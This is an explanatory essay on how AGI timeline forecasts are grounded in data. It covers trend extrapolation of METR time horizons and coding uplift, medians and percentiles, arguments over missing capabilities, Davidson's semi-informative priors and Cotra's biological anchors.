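# How AGI timelines forecasts are grounded in data: the methods and their weaknesses

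## What a timelines forecast consists of

An AGI timelines forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, loosely, AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, though each forecaster defines it somewhat differently. The estimates go back decades and vary widely. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median estimate was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the event. Both examples appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the write-up of a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues.

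AGI has never been built, so forecasters can't estimate its arrival from past cases, as an insurer can when pricing flood cover. Every forecast therefore combines some data with some judgement.

A forecast can be made from almost no data. A review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which treat AI research as a long run of failed trials. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession: after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting one trial a year from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, gives 64 failures by 2020 and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000 gives 43%. The rule also assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is far too high for AGI, so Davidson used a wider family of rules with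 lower starting chances and got 11% by 2050. That result also depends on the start date, the definition of a trial and the first-trial probability, none of which can be determined from the record of failures.

Most of the forecasts that people now argue about start from a trend instead.

### The five parts

A trend-based forecast needs a milestone, which is the exact event it dates, and a measured quantity that grows as AI gets closer to that event. It also needs a curve, which is an assumption about how the quantity will grow, and a threshold, which is the value at which the forecaster will consider the milestone reached. The forecaster then usually adjusts the resulting date by hand. An unusually clear example is the simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Its measured quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at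 AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus 1.

| Part | Kokotajlo's version, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder: a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Measured quantity | Coding uplift minus 1, with uplift now at 2x |
| Curve | Exponential, doubling every 5 months |
| Threshold | An uplift of 20x |
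| Final adjustment | One month earlier than the date from the group's full model |

Each of these numbers rests partly on judgement. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo had a controlled study pointing to between 1.04x and 1.2x, which the researchers who ran it thought too low, and a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic averaging 4x. He settled on 2x. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, and he lengthened it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He also used judgement to lower the threshold from the full model's 32x to 20x.

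### The basic formula

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its value after some time is the present value multiplied by 2 once for every doubling time that has passed. Set that equal to the threshold, solve for the time, and the result is

time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value).

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. In Kokotajlo's example, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling. The forecast date is therefore spring 2028.

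Round numbers show better how the formula behaves. Take a present value of 1:

| Doubling time | Time to a threshold of 1,000 | Time to a threshold of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 5 years | about 10 years |
| 4 months | about 3.3 years | about 6.6 years |

In the top row, a thousandfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only five years. If a forecaster gets the threshold or the present value wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, which here is six months or four. Extrapolating an exponential is attractive largely because the date is fairly insensitive to a bad guess about the end point.

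A timelines forecast can rest on very bad guesses. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he did not know whether Automated Coder would need an 80%-success horizon of one month or 100 years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or slightly over ten doublings.

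An error in the doubling time, by contrast, makes the whole wait proportionally longer or shorter. METR (2026), the research organisation that measures these horizons, got a doubling time of 196.5 days from its full series and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. Ten doublings would take 5.4 years at the first rate and 3.6 at the second. Ajeya Cotra ran into the same problem with forecasts covering a single year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that the best measured horizon at the start of the year was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. A month after making her forecasts, she already thought them much too conservative.

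Both inputs can change at once. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that between January and April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for Automated Coder from three years to one, and his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By the formula, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or a bit over six months at the new pace, and the shorter doubling time cuts the remaining wait by 27%. His median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The formula will not reproduce that shift exactly, because the group's full model has many more components. Kokotajlo changed the doubling time because of new measurements, and said he lowered the threshold because of how impressive he found one new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

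### What the trend leaves open

A series of measurements shows where AI is and how fast it has moved, but it doesn't show where the threshold is. Finding that from data would require measuring an AI that had already reached the milestone, which can't be done in advance. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that there might be no finite time horizon that corresponds to Automated Coder. This is largely why the group came to prefer coding uplift, which is much closer in meaning to the milestone but harder to measure. Forecasters seem to face this tradeoff quite generally, since a quantity that a laboratory can measure cleanly tends to be only loosely related to the event they care about.

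Even the clean measurements are disputed. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, and argues that the time horizon describes performance on benchmarks and greatly overstates the length of task that AI completes in real research work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

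The other large gap is the future shape of the curve. Suppose growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a six-month doubling time, the quantity grows 1,000-fold in 3.3 years instead of 5, and 1,000,000-fold in 4.4 years instead of 10. After five years it is infinite. An infinite value can make sense for a time horizon, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. Growth can also slow if chip production, investment or energy run short.

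Past data give only weak evidence about which of these shapes is right. The time horizon trend has been steeper since 2024 than before, and Kokotajlo considered two explanations in December 2025. One was that a superexponential was beginning. The other was that AI companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and would not be able to keep doing so at that pace. He leaned towards the second, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. His model still used a superexponential curve, on theoretical grounds. Switching to a plain exponential, with everything else fixed, delayed its forecast for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

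### Effective compute and the ECI

The horizontal axis so far has been calendar time, but AI improves because companies train models with more computation and find better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training computation by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computation, and its algorithms now need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. A forecaster who plots capability against effective compute can consider how the date would change if data-centre growth slowed or if AI started to speed up the research itself, neither of which a plot against calendar time can represent.

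Effective compute cannot be defined without some measure of capability, because deciding what counts as "the same result" requires one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem, and also doubts that a single number for training computation still determines what a model can do.

One candidate for the missing measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In the August 2026 version of the AI Futures model, every tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of ECI points. The group put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. The formula then only requires dividing the remaining points by the yearly gain, so a milestone 30 points away is two years off. Again, the index does not specify how many points away the milestone is.

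### Medians, percentiles and the most likely year

Careful forecasters give a spread of dates. The median is the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance. Lifland's forecast for Automated Coder in December 2025 had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. This skew is normal, since the milestone cannot arrive before the forecast is made and may take a very long time. These dates were his all-things-considered forecast. The median from the model alone was late 2030, and he moved it later mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

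The mode, or most likely single year, differs from the median, and mixing up the two has caused confusion. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted the year the group thought most likely. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released its new model, several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project objected to this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's AGI median by then was December 2030, almost four years later than 2027 but between two and three years later than his previous median. The newspapers had also used a run of the model with every input set to its median value, and the result of such a run can differ from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs.

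Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues for considering the whole distribution of possible dates. One of Kokotajlo's distributions gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Someone making plans has to be ready for all four possibilities, which a single median year does not show.

### Which event, exactly

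Several milestones recur in timelines forecasts. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone concerns only coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, including choosing what to investigate. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI, but when it plots "AGI" dates it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Older work often forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

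These events can be years apart, so two forecasts with different dates may not disagree. In January 2026, for example, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for Automated Coder and January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Epoch AI warned that the averages in its review, which tabulated forecasts as they stood in 2022, pooled predictions of slightly different things. Forecasters do sometimes disagree about the same milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said in November that SAR would probably arrive during 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, that he put the chance somewhat below 50%.

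Ord prefers to forecast when AI could take over from humanity or has doubled the rate of technological progress. People may argue for years about whether either has happened, and a reader of his essay pressed him for sharper definitions. Ord accepted that his thresholds were vague. But a precise alternative, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, makes the date depend on the last few jobs to be replaced, which perhaps stay human for legal reasons and tell us little about the danger. He would rather have a vague forecast of the event that matters. That seems right for planning, though it makes the forecast much harder to score.

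### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast for SAR is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast has to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Including the possibility of a slowdown moves the median past 2027, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

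Published forecasts have not always made clear which kind they are. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. It has since settled on forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This affects how people can check the forecasts later. If companies pause in 2027 and no SAR appears, that won't show the November forecast was wrong, because progress will have been slower than was feasible. Lifland and colleagues would welcome that outcome, since the same post calls for an industry-wide pause.

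## Arguments about whether current AI methods can reach AGI

Extending a trend to AGI assumes that the methods behind the trend can get that far, and many people doubt it. Today, companies start by training a very large neural network to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, let it think for longer, and connect it to tools and memory so that it can work as an agent on tasks with many steps. If this approach, known as the current paradigm, is sufficient, AGI mainly requires more computation and engineering. Otherwise, someone has to invent what is missing, and forecasters have to guess how long that will take.

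The AI Futures Project calls this way of forecasting "intuition informed by arguments". People read the arguments, decide which ones are good and arrive at a date. They can be more systematic by listing the abilities that AI seems to lack, usually continual learning, data efficiency, reliability on long tasks and original thought. For each ability, they ask whether the current paradigm will produce it and, if not, how long a new paradigm will take.

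### What may be missing

Continual learning means getting better on the job. A new employee improves a lot over the first few months, whereas a language model does most of its learning before the work begins. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that this made it hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, and that this difficulty, rather than stodgy management, was why large companies hadn't rebuilt their work around them.

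Daniel Kokotajlo is generally unimpressed by lists of what AI can't do, since AI has overcome so many supposed limitations over the past decade. But in December 2025 he accepted continual learning and data efficiency as two plausible gaps. He thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, but he wasn't sure. He also thought AI could perhaps automate AI research without it. A system could instead keep very large files of notes, and companies could regularly update its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and quickly build new training environments for it. He expected the missing ideas to follow soon after research sped up.

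This reply shifts the question from what AGI needs to what AI research needs, which may be much less. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists this question among the four biggest disagreements in the field. To automate AI research, an AI might need the insight of a star researcher, or it might manage with mediocre judgement, great speed and enormous numbers of copies.

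People also learn from far fewer examples than AI does. Reinforcement learning is especially inefficient, because a model may generate hundreds of pages of reasoning and then be told only whether its answer was right, not which steps helped. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice organisation that follows AI closely, reported an estimate by Toby Ord that this training might get a millionth as much out of each unit of computation as text prediction does. It soon added that the estimate relied on thin data from early reasoning models. Some researchers also thought the comparison overlooked what mattered, because reinforcement learning had let models complete tasks that older ones failed no matter how much reasoning they generated. Kokotajlo suggested that a system might get the many extra examples it needs by learning from all of its deployed copies at once.

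Long tasks are hard because errors compound. If an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. Benjamin Todd uses roughly this example in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) to explain why AI tends to be bad at a type of task and then suddenly improve.

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles in the meantime. Companies had used more data and computation, and the models made fewer mistakes per step. But Karpathy was writing about programming, where a computer can check much of the work, and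 the remarks Wiblin quotes don't include a new date for AGI.

Todd thinks the best argument against AGI by 2030 is that, although AI will probably become superhuman at maths and coding, most jobs also include ill-defined work whose results take months to show. Companies can't easily train a model on such work by trial and reward. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes that half ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

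Some evidence for this view comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by putting it in charge of real businesses. Its AI agents run a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. According to Wiblin, the café's agent hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Todd replies that METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, so AI may just have started at a lower level on such work. But those tasks are much tidier than running a café, and Wiblin thinks no existing test can show whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is growing or shrinking.

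The objection that AI can't think originally has held up worst. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous mathematical puzzle. Wiblin didn't change his forecast, because the model had worked methodically through the options and he saw no flash of insight. Todd credits AI with solving hundreds of important mathematical problems in October, and in November Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if some of these proofs turn out to contain errors, it is now hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people have already written. A critic can still doubt that AI will choose good research questions, since checking whether a question was worth asking is harder for a computer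 than checking a proof.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a broader objection in 2022. He argued that some of what people know about the world isn't in any text, so a language model can't learn it. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this example fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily. His broader argument may still hold, since a model can answer questions about physics without being able to act competently in the physical world.

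Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, and Wiblin also considers the ability to generalise further a possible missing ingredient. Drawing on an article by Helen Toner, 80,000 Hours reported that LeCun and Marcus both once thought AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, but now expected it in about ten years. A sceptic about current methods can therefore still expect AGI fairly soon, if they think the missing ideas will be found quickly.

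### Turning missing ideas into a date

Suppose AGI needs one idea that nobody has had yet, and that ideas of this kind arrive at random, once a decade on average. The chance of getting it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which reaches 50% after about seven years. If AGI needs two such ideas, and researchers can't start looking for the second until they have found the first, the median wait is about 17 years. For three in sequence, it is about 27 years.

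In general, for a rate *r* and *k* ideas in sequence, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*) × [1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

and the median wait is the value of *t* that makes this 50%.

| Ideas per year | One missing | Two in sequence | Three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 17 years | 27 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 8.4 years | 13.4 years |
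| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |

If researchers can look for all the ideas at once, and each idea has its own discovery rate of 0.1 a year, the waits shrink to about 12 years for two ideas and 16 for three. Developing the ideas into a working system would take more time.

No data establish how often advances arrive. Todd writes that new drivers of progress, such as training models to reason, have appeared every one or two years, while more fundamental advances, such as deep learning itself or the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), have come about once a decade. The calculated median wait for continual learning, for instance, is seven years if it would be a fundamental advance, but under a year and a half if it would be just another driver. There have been only a handful of fundamental advances from which to estimate a rate, and the rate may not stay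 constant. It could rise as companies hire more researchers and get more help from AI, or fall as good ideas become harder to find.

The number of missing ideas is no easier to determine. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that no ideas are missing, 30% that one is, 20% that two are and 10% that three are. If ideas are found one after another at an average rate of 0.1 a year, this implies a 65% chance of having them all within ten years. Reversing the four percentages lowers that chance to 34%. Even if forecasters knew that exactly one idea was missing and that the rate was right, there would still be a 10% chance of finding it within about a year and a 10% chance of waiting more than 23 years.

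Kokotajlo has considered adding something like this to his forecasts, as a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend.

### A yearly chance from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates the yearly chance of AGI without trying to list what AI still lacks. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much labour and computation went into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI. He asks what probability that person should assign to AGI by 2036.

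Davidson replaces the 50% starting chance in Laplace's rule with an adjustable one, *p*. In the version he mainly uses, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is

1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*p*)

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1). Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *p* at 1/300, 64 years of failure bring the yearly chance down to 1 in 364, and AGI by 2036 has a probability of 4%.

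Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with broader classes of technology, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He considered what first-year chance would be sensible for each class and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

He also tried counting trials differently, so that each one is a given percentage increase in the total research effort or in the computation behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many of these trials would fit into the years before 2036. His estimates of the chance of AGI by then were:

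| What counts as a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall estimate, he put 30% of the initial weight on each way of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition and that the starting chance, the hardest input to pin down, matters most.

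His most useful finding is that decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year would have expected a long run of failures, so that run shouldn't change their mind much. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, a person would mostly need to have believed from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

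Davidson's calculation leaves out everything that AI can do. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, his central calendar-year version lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, because it counts the years of ChatGPT and coding agents as six more years without success. He meant the result as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. But forecasters disagree mainly about that other evidence, so starting from the same 8% wouldn't bring their forecasts much closer together.

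### The swings of 2025 and early 2026

Forecasts based on arguments changed direction twice in little more than a year. Short timelines became popular after OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful AI in two or three. Many people hoped that reinforcement learning on maths and code would also make models better at work that a computer can't check. Training models to follow instructions had set a precedent by carrying over surprisingly well to many kinds of requests.

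During 2025 that hope faded. The models became much better at maths and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours also reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to have come from letting them think for longer, and that the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the predicted date for AGI slipped from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033.

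By then programmers had started using Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they could let it work on substantial projects unsupervised. In late January 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of why timelines had lengthened, and in February it had to add a section on why they had shortened again. By July, Wiblin, who had presented the January explanation, had shortened his own timelines by about a year.

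Wiblin largely withdrew the argument for longer timelines based on thinking time, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what human labour would cost, and that this share wasn't rising as the tasks got longer. The argument that training had carried over less than hoped to other tasks still stood, because Anthropic had apparently improved its agents by training them directly on agents' tasks. No one had visibly solved continual learning either, though coding agents had become very useful without it.

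Measured progress was much steadier than the forecasts. Wiblin points out that GPT-5, which many people considered a flop when it came out in August 2025, was right on the existing trend, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at the same fast pace since September 2024. 80,000 Hours suggested that models might have crossed a threshold of usefulness, which would cause a burst of adoption even if the technology was improving steadily. Forecasters were probably mostly changing how much weight they gave each argument, and nothing in this method limits how much those weights can change.

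AGI timelines shortened again in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Patel was among those who shortened theirs. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but complained that people were reacting to things they should have taken into account months earlier.

### Greenblatt's test

In August 2025, while opinion was still shifting, Ryan Greenblatt checked an argument of this kind against events. He had thought there was a reasonably good case for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and training runs much bigger than GPT-4's might start to produce results. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes what such progress could have looked like by that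 August. Models would have completed eight-hour tasks half the time on METR's tests, come close to full marks on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and scored perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

The companies scaled up, but there was no very large jump. METR's time horizons grew perhaps 50% faster than their historical average, and even that could have been a one-off gain from the release of o3. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

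He changed the 2033 figure so little because the lack of a jump made the fastest routes less likely, but another year of quick progress also made it less likely that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4. For 2029, he split the route into stages. He gave a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to 18 months after that.

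Greenblatt's new forecast soon looked too slow. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, but in July 2026 Wiblin put the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. By then, models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, so they had passed the eight-hour mark within a year of Greenblatt's post. Wiblin knew of no better explanation than more scaling and more reinforcement learning, so the original argument had apparently identified a real cause but got the timing wrong.

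### Arguments that can fail

Greenblatt could test the argument because he had attached a number and a date to it. LeCun's example was also testable, since he named a specific thing that he said no language model would ever learn. In August 2025, Todd made another testable forecast, that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had practically solved the hardest part of FrontierMath by September. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most other forecasters had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

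Some arguments on both sides can fit any result. Whenever AI gains a new ability, a critic who says that it lacks real understanding can decide that the ability didn't require understanding. Todd and Wiblin both observe that whenever one source of progress has run low, researchers have found another. This fairly describes the past few years, but an optimist can use it to explain a fast year by a new source and a slow year by the wait for the next one.

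Both sides can more easily claim to have been right because nobody has agreed where the current "paradigm" ends. If a language model with a huge memory and weekly updates to its weights became the first AGI, Kokotajlo could say the current paradigm had been enough, and Patel could say continual learning had been missing from it.

It helps to say in advance what would count as evidence. Wiblin has said that if AI-run shops like those of Andon Labs start making a profit and competing with human managers, he will take it as a big sign that AGI is close. It is harder to say how many years of failing shops would show that AI needs a new idea. There should be a definite answer to how far training on checkable work carries over to other work, but finding it requires knowing which tasks companies trained their models on, and they mostly keep that secret.

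Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, now only months away. It said this AI would have intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt worked out a more precise version of the prediction and explained why he doubted it in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

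## Estimating the computing power AGI needs from the human brain

Trends in AI don't show how much computation AGI would need, so some forecasters infer it from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. They estimate how much computation the brain does, then extend trends in computing to estimate the year when someone could afford enough for AGI. They usually measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

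The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, pioneered the method by estimating how many operations a brain performs each second and asking when computers would match it. Moravec gave a date of 2010 in his book *Mind Children* and in 1999 changed it to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

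A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it intelligent. AI companies now produce that program by training a neural network, and training takes far more computation than running the finished model for a few seconds. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when an AI project could pay for it. She wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) judged it likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

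### Cotra's anchors

Cotra compared a transformative model with the brain in six ways, which she called biological anchors. She gave each a range of possible training requirements and weighted it by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What she counted | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
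| Genome | A model as fast as that network, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that in that case transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

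For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied her central estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by a billion seconds, the roughly 32 years she counted from birth to peak productivity. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, was only about ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft.

But AI needs far more experience than a child does. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played for 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies a head start, such as an intuitive grasp of faces and physics. To account for all this, Cotra multiplied her figure by 1,000, a number she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and got 10²⁷.

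Cotra then reasoned that if AlphaStar's computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. That median is the brain-based estimate of 10²⁴ multiplied by 10,000, a factor that came from her own judgement.

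For the three horizon anchors, she used a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought human-designed systems would probably be less efficient than it. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. She estimated 3 × 10¹⁴ from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. *K* and *α* determine how many training examples a network of that size needs. With *α* at about 0.8, doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples.

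The last input is *H*, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be one word for predicting the next word, and years for running a company. The medium-horizon anchor has a median *H* of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so each example requires about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A total of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP then corresponds to 10¹⁴ examples, or about 100 billion years of experience.

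Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills over months, as people do, but that it might acquire most of what it needed from much shorter examples. To see how much this mattered, she imagined that some fraction of the training went to skills lasting about a second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills lasting ten times as long, and so on. Nobody knew the fraction, but at 80% the effective horizon would be 15 minutes, and at 20% it would be 4.4 years, which would require about 150,000 times as much training computation.

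Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons, 10¹⁶ seconds, by a guess at the combined computation of all our ancestors and their contemporaries at a typical moment, 10²⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed that a typical ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode worm. She said she had spent the least time on this anchor.

She was sceptical of the genome anchor because mice have about as much genetic information as people. By the anchor's reasoning, training a small model that could learn a new video game within minutes should have cost only about $2 million, yet researchers had tried and failed to build such models.

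Cotra combined the anchors by mixing their distributions in proportion to the weights. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. A mixture is reasonable if the anchors are rival theories and one of them is right. But the weights are then opinions about which theory is right, and measuring the brain can't settle that question.

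### From computation to a date

Cotra needed three trends to turn these requirements into dates. Epoch AI, in a summary of her report, lists them:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- After a rapid increase up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

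Together these make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra started from a 2025 training run costing $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times as much. At that growth rate, this takes about 20 years, so the forecast date is 2045, or slightly later because spending would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s.

Cotra used the whole distribution to calculate, for each year, the probability that the requirement had fallen below what the largest project could afford. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

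The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the full range, including the tails of their distributions, at 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. If compute grows 2.5x a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by only two and a half years, but the 13 orders of magnitude between the medians amount to 33 years.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and become more confident that deep learning would meet it.

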